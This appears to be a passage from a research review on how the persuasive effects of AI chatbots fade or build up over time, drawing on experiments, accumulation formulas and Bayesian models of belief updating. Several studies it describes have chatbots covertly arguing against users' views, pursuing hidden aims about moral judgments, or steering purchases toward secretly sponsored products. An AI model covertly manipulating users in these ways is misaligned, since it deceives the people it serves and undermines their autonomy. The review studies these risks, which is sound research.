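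The AI's effect may have started larger than the human persuaders' effect and faded at the same rate. The AI was still more persuasive by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), but this doesn't show that persuasion by AI lasts longer, because its effect was much larger to begin with. If the human persuaders had kept 14% of their effect, as the AI did, they would have had 1.0 points left, which is well inside their confidence interval. The AI's advantage would then have been 0.8 points, which also fits the data.

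The AI's effects did not fade measurably faster than the debaters', which is a little surprising. The AI answered almost instantly with about 294 words at a time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. That gave people less chance to examine the AI's claims and argue back, and according to the elaboration likelihood model, changes of mind that involve less scrutiny should fade sooner. The team also tested a version of the AI that wrote at human speed and length. Comparing how long the two versions' effects last would test this more directly.

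The long delay helps rule out the explanation that the original results came from participants trying to please the researchers. People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which could inflate a rating at the end of a conversation, but few would still be doing this ten months later.

In the donation experiment, the AI had raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers. When people could give from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the difference was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If the effect on donations had faded to 14% of its original size, as the effect on attitudes did, the difference would have been 2.1 pence, which the experiment couldn't distinguish from no lasting effect. A second donation is also a different decision from the first, because someone may still be persuaded that the charity does good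 work but think she has already done her share.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, meaning they did not publish a plan for it in advance. Some people also took part several times, occasionally discussing the same policy again, so the figures don't always describe the effect of a single conversation.

### Does the decay slow down?

Decay at a constant rate from 40% after one month would leave only 0.01% after ten, far below the measured 14%. Several of the curves that Hill and colleagues used for political ads come much closer when they pass through 40% after one month:

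| Curve | Share remaining after ten months |
|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.01% |
| Weibull | About 5% |
| Power law, with time in days | 22% |
| Measured in AI conversations | 14% (about 3% to 26%) |

The range in the last row is the confidence interval for the later effect divided by the immediate effect. Both curves that flatten out fall within this range, so the data don't rule out either one.

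The decay would slow considerably after the first month. An effect that falls to 40% of its initial size in a month has a half-life of about 23 days. A fall from 40% to 14% over the next nine months implies a half-life of about six months, though with the uncertainty in the last measurement it could be anywhere from two and a half to fourteen months.

The two measurements come from experiments that used different AI models, issues and persuasion strategies. The 2025 experiments covered 707 political issues and eight strategies, while the later conversations covered ten policies and used the strategy that had worked best before, supplying plenty of information. These differences may have made the later effects more durable, but for the decay to be constant, the later conversations would have had to keep about 82% of their effect after one month, twice as much as in the earlier experiment.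 Both studies used paid British participants and text conversations about policy, so a difference that large seems less likely than slowing decay. Following up with the same people after one month and again after ten would show whether the decay slows.

The decay of the average effect can slow over time even if each person's decay rate stays constant, so a slowdown doesn't show that persuasion becomes more durable in any individual. Suppose that 70% of the immediate effect has a half-life of 12 days and the other 30% has a half-life of nine months. The first part might come from people who were only briefly impressed, and the second from people who found an argument they kept using. Together, 40% of the immediate effect remains after one month and 14% after ten months. Decay slows because most of the short-lived part is gone by the end of the first month, leaving mainly the longer-lasting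 part.

### Moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all this, because it reports that the effects grew. In the experiment, 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the rating without revealing this aim, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs are better. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios again.

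| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues found no significant rise or fall in ratings between the end of the conversation and two weeks later. They base their claim that the effects strengthened on the standardised effect sizes, which were larger after two weeks. For leniency, for example, the size rose from 0.83 to 1.05. But average leniency ratings fell by the same further 0.17 points after the neutral conversations as after the others, so the difference between the two did not grow.

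Regression to the mean further weakens the case for growth. People had 13 seconds to give each rating, and someone who would normally choose 6 might choose 8 in a hurry. The chatbot would then argue for leniency because of that 8, but the person's next rating would probably be lower whatever the chatbot said. The neutral scenarios in the table don't correct for this, because they mix high and low starting ratings, whose later changes partly cancel out.

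The team therefore also compared scenarios with similar starting ratings. Right after the conversations, ratings had changed only where the chatbot had tried to change them, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, ratings fell significantly for neutral scenarios that had started above 5, but not for scenarios in which the chatbot had argued for leniency. The team takes this as evidence that the chatbot's effect lasted. However, the neutral ratings were moving towards the leniency ratings, so E(t) was shrinking. The corresponding comparison for strictness was not statistically significant.

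People's ratings of how severely the wrongdoer deserved punishment also give little evidence that the chatbot's effect grew over time. The overall effect was detectable right after the conversation but not two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, ratings did become significantly harsher by the follow-up, but this analysis has the same problem with low starting ratings. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden aim can shift moral judgments during a conversation, but weak evidence about how those judgments change afterwards.

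### Why conspiracy beliefs might last longer

In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, the effect did not detectably shrink over two months, whereas the effect on political attitudes fell by more than half in one month. Costello and colleagues suggest that their participants took the central route to persuasion, thinking seriously about the AI's arguments. This explanation is circular, because part of their evidence for it is that the effect lasted. The AI in the 2026 study of expert persuaders also argued carefully, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and people typically spent 14 minutes with it, yet most of the effect faded. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological process is hard to confirm, because every conversation was different and mixed arguments with social cues.

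The change may have lasted partly because the AI answered each believer's own evidence. Someone who believes that the Moon landing was a hoax because a flag appears to wave in a photograph may have no reason left once she learns why it looked that way. Support for a tax rests on many considerations, including values that facts can't refute, and these may gradually return her to her earlier view. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of tailoring policy arguments, including giving the AI people's own explanations of their views. On average, tailoring added less than half a point to the immediate effect. It could still make an effect last longer, but testing that would require comparing tailored and untailored conversations at a later follow-up.

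Being about a fact is evidently not enough to make a belief change last. Half the effect of the fact-checks that Coppock, Gross and colleagues tested during the 2020 election had gone after a little over two weeks. The simpler idea that facts stick better than preferences is therefore an incomplete explanation, even if people who have learned that a conspiracy theory is false don't need to weigh it up again.

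What people hear after the conversation could matter more. The Americans who had discussed Harris and Trump went back to a presidential campaign in which both sides were competing for their votes. Someone who has just given up a theory about the Moon landing may not hear it mentioned for months. Some of the conspiracy theories were still in the news, however. Conversations about fraud in the 2020 election initially lowered belief by 10.6 points, and those about COVID-19 by 11.8. If later messages cause the decay, these changes should have faded faster than changes in belief about old, rarely discussed events.

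The follow-up question may also have helped the effect last. People in the conspiracy experiment again saw the AI's summary of their own theory, a sentence they had probably seen nowhere else. Seeing it could easily have reminded them of the conversation and its arguments. A question about a familiar policy is a weaker reminder, since people have come across the policy in many other places. To check this, researchers could ask a random half of the participants about the same theory in different words.

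Large changes in belief may also last longer than small ones. In the 2024 experiment, 27% of the believers who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Some of them may have decided that the theory was probably false and remembered that conclusion, whereas someone who moves from 50 to 60 on a policy has decided very little. In the 2026 experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one, although the average effects were similar. If large changes last longer, the effects of debunking would outlast those of promoting false theories. Researchers could test this with little risk by using harmless claims, such as a disputed detail of ancient history, and correcting the false ones only after the last survey.

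## Repeated influence and how it adds up

In most of the experiments so far, people received only one message or had one conversation. Campaigns repeat their ads, though, and many people talk to the same chatbot every day. If each new exposure comes before the last one has worn off, the effects can add up even though each one fades.

### The accumulation formula

Suppose a chatbot slips an argument for the local tax into one conversation a week. Each argument raises a user's support by d points, and a share r of the effect she has built up survives until the next argument. Just after the first argument, the effect is d. A week later rd is left, and the second argument brings the effect to d + rd. After n arguments it is

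d(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = d(1 − r^n)/(1 − r).

If r is below 1, r^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the effect just after each argument approaches

d/(1 − r).

If each weekly argument adds 1 point (d = 1) and 80% of the effect remains a week later (r = 0.8), the effect levels off at 5 points. It gets about halfway there in three weeks. Once it levels off, the user loses 1 point during each week and the next argument restores it, so the effect moves between 4 and 5 points for as long as the arguments continue. If nothing faded, a year of weekly arguments would add up to 52 points.

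A weekly retention of 80% is realistic for some conversations with AI. The effect of talking to GPT-4o fell to 40% of its initial size after a month, which means it kept about 81% each week if it fell at a constant rate. Other effects fade much faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 standard deviations, but a week later the effect was 0.05 and no longer significant. If only 11% of the effect remained each week, the effect of weekly conversations would level off at 0.52, barely above the 0.46 from a single conversation.

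Small errors in r, the weekly retention rate, matter most when r is close to 1. The total effect of the 1-point argument levels off at 10 points if r is 90%, and at 20 points if it is 95%.

The formula also assumes a constant rate of decay, but the effects of AI conversations probably fade quickly at first and slowly later. In the previous section's example, which fits the measurements after one month and ten months, 70% of the effect has a half-life of 12 days and the other 30% has a half-life of nine months. The table shows what weekly arguments worth 1 point each would add up to under different kinds of decay.

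| How each argument's effect fades | After 8 weeks | After a year | Six months after the year ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 80% every week | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| 70% fades quickly, 30% slowly | 4.3 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Doesn't fade | 8.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

An eight-week experiment could not distinguish the first two rows, although after a year one effect is more than twice as large as the other. The slow part makes up little of the effect of any single conversation, but it accounts for most of the effect that builds up over a year.

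### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every argument is equally strong, but an argument is usually less persuasive when people have heard it before. If each one adds 10% less than the one before, and 80% of the effect still remains from one week to the next, the total peaks at 2.7 points after six or seven weeks and is almost zero after a year. If growing trust in the chatbot instead made each argument 1% stronger than the last, the total would be 8 points after a year and still rising.

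Repetition may also change how fast the effect fades. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, the five-wave survey about climate change, reports that persuasion lasted longer when messages were repeated. If repetition raised weekly retention from 80% to 90%, the level at which the effect settles would double from 5 points to 10.

The formula has no ceiling either. A 10-point conversation every week would level off at 50 points, which is impossible for someone who already supports the tax at 60 out of 100. One way to add saturation is to assume that each argument closes a fixed share of the gap between the current effect and a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10 points and each argument closes a tenth of the gap. The first argument still adds 1 point, but later ones add less. The level L just after each argument then settles where

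L = 0.8L + 0.1(10 − 0.8L),

which gives 3.6 points instead of 5. Without any fading, the effect would approach 10 points rather than 52 after a year.

Persuasion seems to level off within a single sitting. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told an AI arguing against conspiracy theories to keep its replies short. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 was only 52% more persuasive than one written message. This may not apply to arguments spread over weeks, because people forget some of what they heard between sittings and repeating an argument can restore it.

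Finally, listeners may start to resist. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the AI was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who saw it pushed back more. If a user got this warning from the start and it worked equally well every week, each argument for the tax would add 0.72 points and the effect would level off at 3.6. If she were first warned after a year, the effect would fall gradually from 5 points towards 3.6 over the following weeks as the earlier arguments wore off, unless she also reconsidered them.

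People may not resist an AI just because they know it is meant to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants about the AI's purpose made no detectable difference. People may even resist an AI less than they would resist a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince an AI. The participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with political views people care about.

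### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated influence in conditions close to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without this modification. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

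Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. With roughly a thousand people per group, 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero, but the experiment should have detected an effect half the size of the open conversation's.

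The covert effect could be small because the policy rarely came up, because the covert arguments were weak, or because their effects had faded by the end. Each of these invented cases would produce the same average:

| Who discussed the policy, and when | Effect of each discussion | Average effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One user in ten, just before the final survey | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| Every user, once a week | 0.008, keeping 80% a week | 0.034 |
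| Every user, once, eight weeks before the final survey | 0.20, keeping 80% a week | 0.034 |

In the first case, covert arguments are nearly as persuasive as the open conversation, but most people never see them. In the second, people see them constantly and hardly react. We can't tell from the average which case is closer to the truth, but we could from conversation logs, which record how often the policy came up. Users who raised the policy probably cared more about it than other users, so they should be compared with people who raised it with the unmodified chatbot.

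Low exposure is probably a large part of the explanation, since few people bring up one particular economic policy every week. Higher exposure would also explain why covert persuasion can work well elsewhere. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked a book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or an AI. The researchers had designated a fifth of the products as sponsored without telling participants. Persuasion by the AI nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products. Everyone who used the AI was asking it about books, the product it was promoting, and chose one moments later. Exposure isn't the only difference, though, because choosing a book is a much smaller matter than giving up a political opinion.

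The two effects in the covert experiment were probably also measured after different delays. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so 0.36 is most likely its immediate effect, while some covert arguments may have been weeks old by the final survey. But this can't explain the whole gap, because if 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, that would still be 0.14, about four times the covert effect.

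Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Their conclusion is convincing for an issue that people seldom discuss, whether the covert arguments were rare or weak. It is less reassuring for subjects that people raise with a chatbot every day, such as their health or relationships, because if low exposure explains the result, people would not have that protection there.

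### Studies with several AI sessions

Another large experiment on repeated conversations varied how much an AI acted like a friend to its users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some people and colder and more formal for others. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had one such conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

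In one experiment, people who had talked to the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100, right after the last of 21 conversations over a month. In the other, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant a month after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief takes repeated conversations to form, but it could also have formed in one conversation and faded before they measured it. They also didn't randomise who took part in which experiment.

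The numbers don't fit simple addition very well. If one conversation still had an effect of 0.9 points a month later, 21 equally strong conversations within a month should have had an effect of at least 18 points, but the measured effect was 4.9. Either the later conversations added much less than the first, or the true remaining effect of one conversation was only about 0.2 points, which the smaller experiment couldn't have distinguished from 0.9.

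Other effects changed differently over the month. People who talked to the warmer versions saw the AI as 14 points more like a friend, but this view had formed by the end of the first week and then stayed the same. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness about the conversations ending grew, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. A single accumulation rate for "the influence of AI" would therefore be wrong for most of these effects.

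Most of the multi-session studies published in 2026 are harder to interpret:

- Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, had Americans talk to animated characters about sustainable shopping. All four characters immediately increased the choice of sustainable products. About two months later, only people who had talked to a beluga whale still differed significantly from those who had talked to nobody. Just 287 of the 576 participants came back, and the study included another session in between, so the result can't separate a lasting first effect from a renewed one.
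- *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study of 67 people, presented at a conference in 2026. An AI helped them judge whether news items were real. Their accuracy rose by 21% while they had its help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. If people come to rely on an AI in this way, its later arguments may meet less scrutiny. But everyone in the study used the AI, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.
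- Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, published data on 770 Italians who discussed one topic with the same AI in four weekly sessions. After each session, people rated how far it had changed their opinion. These ratings can't simply be summed, because someone who reports a change every week may be moving back and forth. There was also no group without conversations, and 2,644 people had originally registered.

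### Sustained media exposure

Newspapers and television have repeated their messages for far longer than any AI experiment has lasted. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites a study by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof as evidence that this repeated exposure can change attitudes in the long run. Many people in Merseyside stopped buying *The Sun*, a tabloid hostile to the European Union, after its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. Foos and Bischof found that attitudes to the EU became more favourable there than in comparable places. The boycott lasted for decades, so the difference reflects the combined effect of many articles, as well as what people read instead and what they heard from neighbours who had also stopped reading the paper.

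In a shorter experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month in 2020. Some of the viewers' beliefs and attitudes changed, but the effects had largely receded about two months after the payments ended, when most of the viewers had returned to their old viewing habits. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change would have lasted if they had watched neither channel.

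Sustained exposure to the other side doesn't always persuade people. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe two field experiments on Twitter. In one, replacing people's feeds with posts from the other side increased their engagement but not their reported understanding of that side. In the other, recommending accounts with opposing views made users less willing to talk to someone who held them. If each exposure has no effect or a negative one, repeating it won't persuade people.

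### Will everyday influence stay small?

Those who expect little influence from everyday AI use argue that attention is scarcer than persuasive skill. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes this case, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, gives figures from the 2026 US midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. If each voter who replied moved by 10 points, the average effect on all targeted voters would be 0.17 points. If the campaign repeated this every week and 80% of the effect lasted from one week to the next, the average would stay below 1 point.

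Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. According to Simon, they estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving is much smaller than the AI's advantage in conversation might suggest.

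Ordinary conversations with language models may also have little persuasive effect to accumulate. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side had a large and significant effect on people's answers, while the same models without such instructions had no detectable effect.

Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls had predicted in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots because most of the money went to ads made with AI's help, not to conversations, and many other things can make an election result differ from the polls.

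Those who expect the influence to grow can reply that a chatbot already has the attention of people who open it every day. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month with the warmer versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, while one conversation had no significant effect. More use would mean more exposures. The models are also improving. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. In the formula, doubling the effect of each exposure doubles the final level, while halving the time between exposures somewhat less than doubles it when retention is 80% a week.

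Accumulation alone would probably not make the covert chatbot's influence large. Suppose its effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from equally strong arguments every week. After a full year of them, the effect would be about 0.04 if 80% survived each week, and about 0.10 with the mixture of fast and slow decay. Even if nothing faded, it would be 0.22, still less than the effect of the one open conversation. For an issue like this, a large average effect would require the topic to come up much more often or the arguments to be much stronger.

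Some users might still be affected much more than the average. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, those users had already moved by about 0.34 standard deviations in eight weeks, and the calculation for the average user is of little use for predicting where they would be after a year.

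## Why Bayesian updates do not fade, and models in which they do

How much repeated influence builds up depends on how much of each effect lasts until the next exposure. Under Bayes' rule, all of it can last, so an argument that changes a voter's belief this week would still count in full a year later. Measured effects usually shrink much sooner. People may not follow the rule, but effects can also shrink among people who do, if they keep hearing other news or if the facts change. People who reason well can also forget.

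### Why an update about a fixed fact is permanent

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The auditor's favourable report from the first section was four times as likely if the tax would pay for itself (80%) as if it wouldn't (20%). The rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio, which gives 12 to 7, or 63%.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. After n messages,

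log-odds = starting log-odds + ln(LR₁) + ln(LR₂) + … + ln(LRₙ),

where LR is the likelihood ratio of each message. The auditor's report adds ln(4), or 1.39, which takes the voter from −0.85 to 0.54. No term in the sum depends on how long ago a message arrived, so the report still adds 1.39 after a year. An equally strong opposing report would bring her back to 30%, but only by subtracting 1.39 of its own. The first report would still count in full.

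Messages can overlap. A leaflet that only repeats the auditor's figures gives her no new evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds zero to her log odds. Overlap changes the size of later terms, but it doesn't make earlier terms shrink with time.

But the effect of a permanent update can change when measured in percentage points. Suppose the council later publishes accounts that are 20 times as probable if the claim is true. A voter who had read the auditor's report moves from 63.2% to 97.2%, and a similar voter who hadn't moves from 30% to 89.6%. The report's effect has dropped from 33.2 points to 7.6, only because both voters are now nearly certain.

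The effect can also grow. If both voters had started at 5%, the report would have raised the reader's belief to 17.4%. Shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would then have raised her belief to 67.8% and the other voter's to 34.5%. The effect would have grown from 12.4 to 33.3 percentage points, which could be mistaken for a sleeper effect, but the difference in log-odds would have stayed at 1.39.

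### How later evidence dilutes a message

Many opinions are about an amount, such as how much the tax would cost a household each year. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, describe the standard model of learning about such a quantity, using a voter's estimate of how honest a politician is. Both the voter's uncertainty and the errors in her information follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Her estimate changes by

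w × (message − old estimate),

where w is the message's precision divided by the total precision of her old estimate and the message. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a source whose figures vary widely around the truth has low precision.

Suppose she expects the tax to cost £50, with a precision of 4, and a leaflet gives an estimate of £100, with a precision of 1. The leaflet's weight is 1/(4 + 1) = 0.20, and her estimate rises to £60. She then sees five more estimates, each with a precision of 1, which average £50. The total precision is now 10, so the leaflet's weight is 0.10 and her estimate is £55. Someone who never saw the leaflet would still be at £50, so the leaflet's effect has halved, from £10 to £5.

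The leaflet's £100 is still in the average, but it makes up a tenth of her evidence instead of a fifth, so it has been diluted rather than forgotten. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for learning systems in general. It defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions, because a justified change of belief need not lose any information, and proves that exact Bayesian updating adapts to new evidence without forgetting.

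Dilution can produce a curve much like the ones measured after persuasion. If neutral evidence arrives at a steady rate, the share of the effect that remains after t months is

1/(1 + kt),

where k is the amount of evidence that arrives each month, relative to what the person had right after the message. This curve falls quickly at first and then slows down. If it passes through 40% after one month, k is 1.5 and about 6% remains after ten months. That is within the range of roughly 3% to 26% measured after conversations with AI.

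Dilution is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. A k of 1.5 means that in one month people took in one and a half times as much information about a policy as they had from everything before, including the conversation. Few policies get that much attention. The model also predicts no decay on a subject that nobody mentions again, because no new information dilutes the message.

### When opinions merge

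With enough shared evidence, dilution can remove almost all of a disagreement. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the theorem with two people, here called Ann and Ben, who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data. If Ben gives some probability to everything Ann considers possible, then Ann can be certain that their predictions about the whole future will become arbitrarily close. For Ben to be certain of this too, Ann must also give some probability to everything he considers possible.

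In the lecture's example, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. Their predictions about the entire future are further apart. The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. (The theorem itself doesn't cover a coin with a rate of exactly 65%, because both people give that exact value zero probability. A different result guarantees agreement in that case.)

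Agreement depends on the condition about what each person considers possible. If one person is certain that the rate is 30% and the other is certain that it is 70%, they will still disagree after a million flips. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

A persuaded voter and a similar voter in the control group are like Ann and Ben, and the message is the source of their disagreement. Unless the message made the persuaded voter completely certain, the theorem applies to them, and shared evidence will eventually bring their predictions together. But the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. It also requires both voters to see the same evidence, which they won't if the message leads one of them to choose different news. And it concerns only predictions about what they will observe. Two people could disagree forever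 about whether a dead politician was sincere if nothing they might still learn bears on the question. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) also covers models in which people never come to agree because they are unsure how to interpret the evidence.

### Why a Bayesian cannot expect her own belief to fade

Before she reads the auditor's report, the voter can work out what she might believe afterwards. A favourable report, which has a 38% chance, would raise her belief to 63%, and an unfavourable one, which has a 62% chance, would lower it to about 10%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 30%, which is what she believes now. This holds for any evidence she might receive. If she expected to become more confident on average, she would have a reason to be more confident now.

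So a Bayesian who assigns a claim a probability of 63% can't expect to believe it less next month, but someone who knows the claim is false can expect the Bayesian's belief to fall. The table shows the average beliefs if a second, independent auditor, as reliable as the first, now reports on the tax.

| | Read the first report | Didn't read it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second report | 63% | 30% |
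| Afterwards, if the claim is true | 76% | 52% |
| Afterwards, if the claim is false | 41% | 20% |
| Afterwards, as the reader of the first report expects | 63% | 41% |

If the claim is false, the second report will probably be unfavourable, and the reader's belief will fall from 63% to 41% on average. She can't predict this because she doesn't know that the claim is false. A liar who persuaded her does know, and should expect the effect to fade if good evidence keeps arriving, but has no reason to expect this if no more evidence arrives.

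The effect of the first report shrinks from 33 points to a little over 20 whether the claim is true or false. If it is true, readers become more confident, but the control group's confidence rises more. The expected-belief property applies to a person's expectation of her own future belief, not to E(t), the difference between two groups. Even a reader should expect E(t) to fall, because she expects other people to move towards her view.

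Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, examine when new evidence can be expected to weaken a false belief. When there are only two possibilities, each new observation lowers belief in the false one on average, but when there are more, it may not. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that 10%, 60% or 70% of residents support the tax, and the truth is 70%. If she asks one resident at random, her belief in the false figure of 60% will rise from 33% to 37.5% on average, because the answer mostly counts against 10%. Honest evidence can therefore strengthen belief in a false claim that is close to the truth for a while, although enough evidence will eventually show that the claim is false.

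*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the expected-belief property to test language models. A model fails if its initial belief predicts the direction of its update, for example because it tends to become more confident in that belief. Such a test needs a wide range of questions, because in an experiment where everyone hears the same false claim, a predictable drift back towards the truth doesn't violate Bayes' rule.

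Philosophers use the name "Reflection" for the requirement that your current belief match the belief you expect to have later, and it has well-known exceptions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes a person who is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget what she ate. Because she eats spaghetti on 10% of evenings, she will then think there is a 10% chance that she had it tonight, but this gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating it. In another example, a magician is so eloquent that he could convince anyone that he knows how a coin landed, and knowing this in advance is no reason to believe him now. Briggs concludes that Reflection binds only people who are certain that they will respond to true evidence by Bayes' rule.

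Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that learning can explain a fading belief only if the present belief is a weighted average of the possible later ones. Suppose a voter is 63% confident in a claim and knows that next month her confidence will be between 35% and 55%, whatever happens in the meantime. No weighted average of numbers in that range is 63%, so no evidence could account for the change. If the claim is about a fixed fact, she must expect to lose information or to reason badly.

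### Facts that change

Many survey questions are about things that change. Suppose a mayor's approval rating is normally about 50%, and from one week to the next it keeps on average 80% of its distance from that level. A voter reads a reliable poll that puts it at 60%. Her best estimate t weeks later is

50 + 10 × 0.8^t,

which is 54.1% after four weeks. She has forgotten nothing, and she still believes that approval was 60% in the week of the poll. That belief is a permanent update. Her estimate for the current week has fallen without breaking the expected-belief property, because on the day she read the poll she already expected approval to be 54.1% four weeks later.

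The estimate fades without new evidence only because approval tends to return to a norm. If approval moved at random with no norm, her best estimate would stay at 60%, and she would only become less sure of it. Old evidence would then lose weight only when new evidence arrived, but faster than through dilution alone. In the leaflet example, suppose the true cost of the tax shifts at random between messages with a variance of 0.05, just enough to cancel the precision she gains from each message. Every new message then gets a weight of 0.20 and reduces the weight of each earlier one by a fifth. After five more messages, the leaflet's weight is 0.20 × 0.8^5, or about 0.07, instead of the 0.10 it would have through dilution alone.

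*On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues, 2018) proves a general result for the Kalman filter, the standard method of tracking a changing quantity through noisy observations. An observation's influence on the forecast falls exponentially with its age if the quantity itself changes randomly. Without such changes, the forecast may depend equally on all past observations.

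Other quantities jump instead of drifting. *Anhedonia and anxiety underlying depressive symptomatology have distinct effects on reward-based decision-making* models people learning how often each of two options gives a reward, when either rate can reset to a new value at any moment. If the mayor's approval had a 20% chance each week of resetting to a level that averages 50%, the voter's estimate after four weeks would again be 54.1%. But the voter would now think there was a 41% chance that approval had not reset and was still 60%.

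These updates are fully rational if the world behaves as the model assumes. The same calculation would be consistent but mistaken if applied to a fixed fact. People seem to make this kind of error. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* reports an experiment in which people predicted random events whose probability never changed. A Bayesian's predictions would have settled down, but people's kept fluctuating and leaned towards recent outcomes. A common explanation is that people wrongly assume the probability is changing. The study proposes instead that precise beliefs take mental effort to maintain, so people save effort by letting old observations fade.

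### Discounting and losing evidence

Some models give old evidence less weight just because it is old. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) examines whether language models treat the evidence in a prompt this way. Its model raises the old belief to a power γ between 0 and 1 before each update, which for a yes-or-no claim multiplies the log-odds by γ. The learner keeps all of its old belief when γ is 1 and almost none of it when γ is close to 0.

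With a weekly γ of 0.8, the voter who read the auditor's report falls from 63% to 55% in four weeks. But a voter in the control group rises from 30% to 41% without hearing anything, because the model also discounts whatever reasons she had for her original view. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023) describes a method that avoids this by discounting only the observations and restoring the part of the prior that would otherwise be lost. The control voter would then stay at 30%, and the reader would fall to 43%.

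*BAM* (2022) expresses such methods in a common form by assigning a weight to each past observation. An observation's effect fades only if older observations get lower weights, not if all weights are reduced equally.

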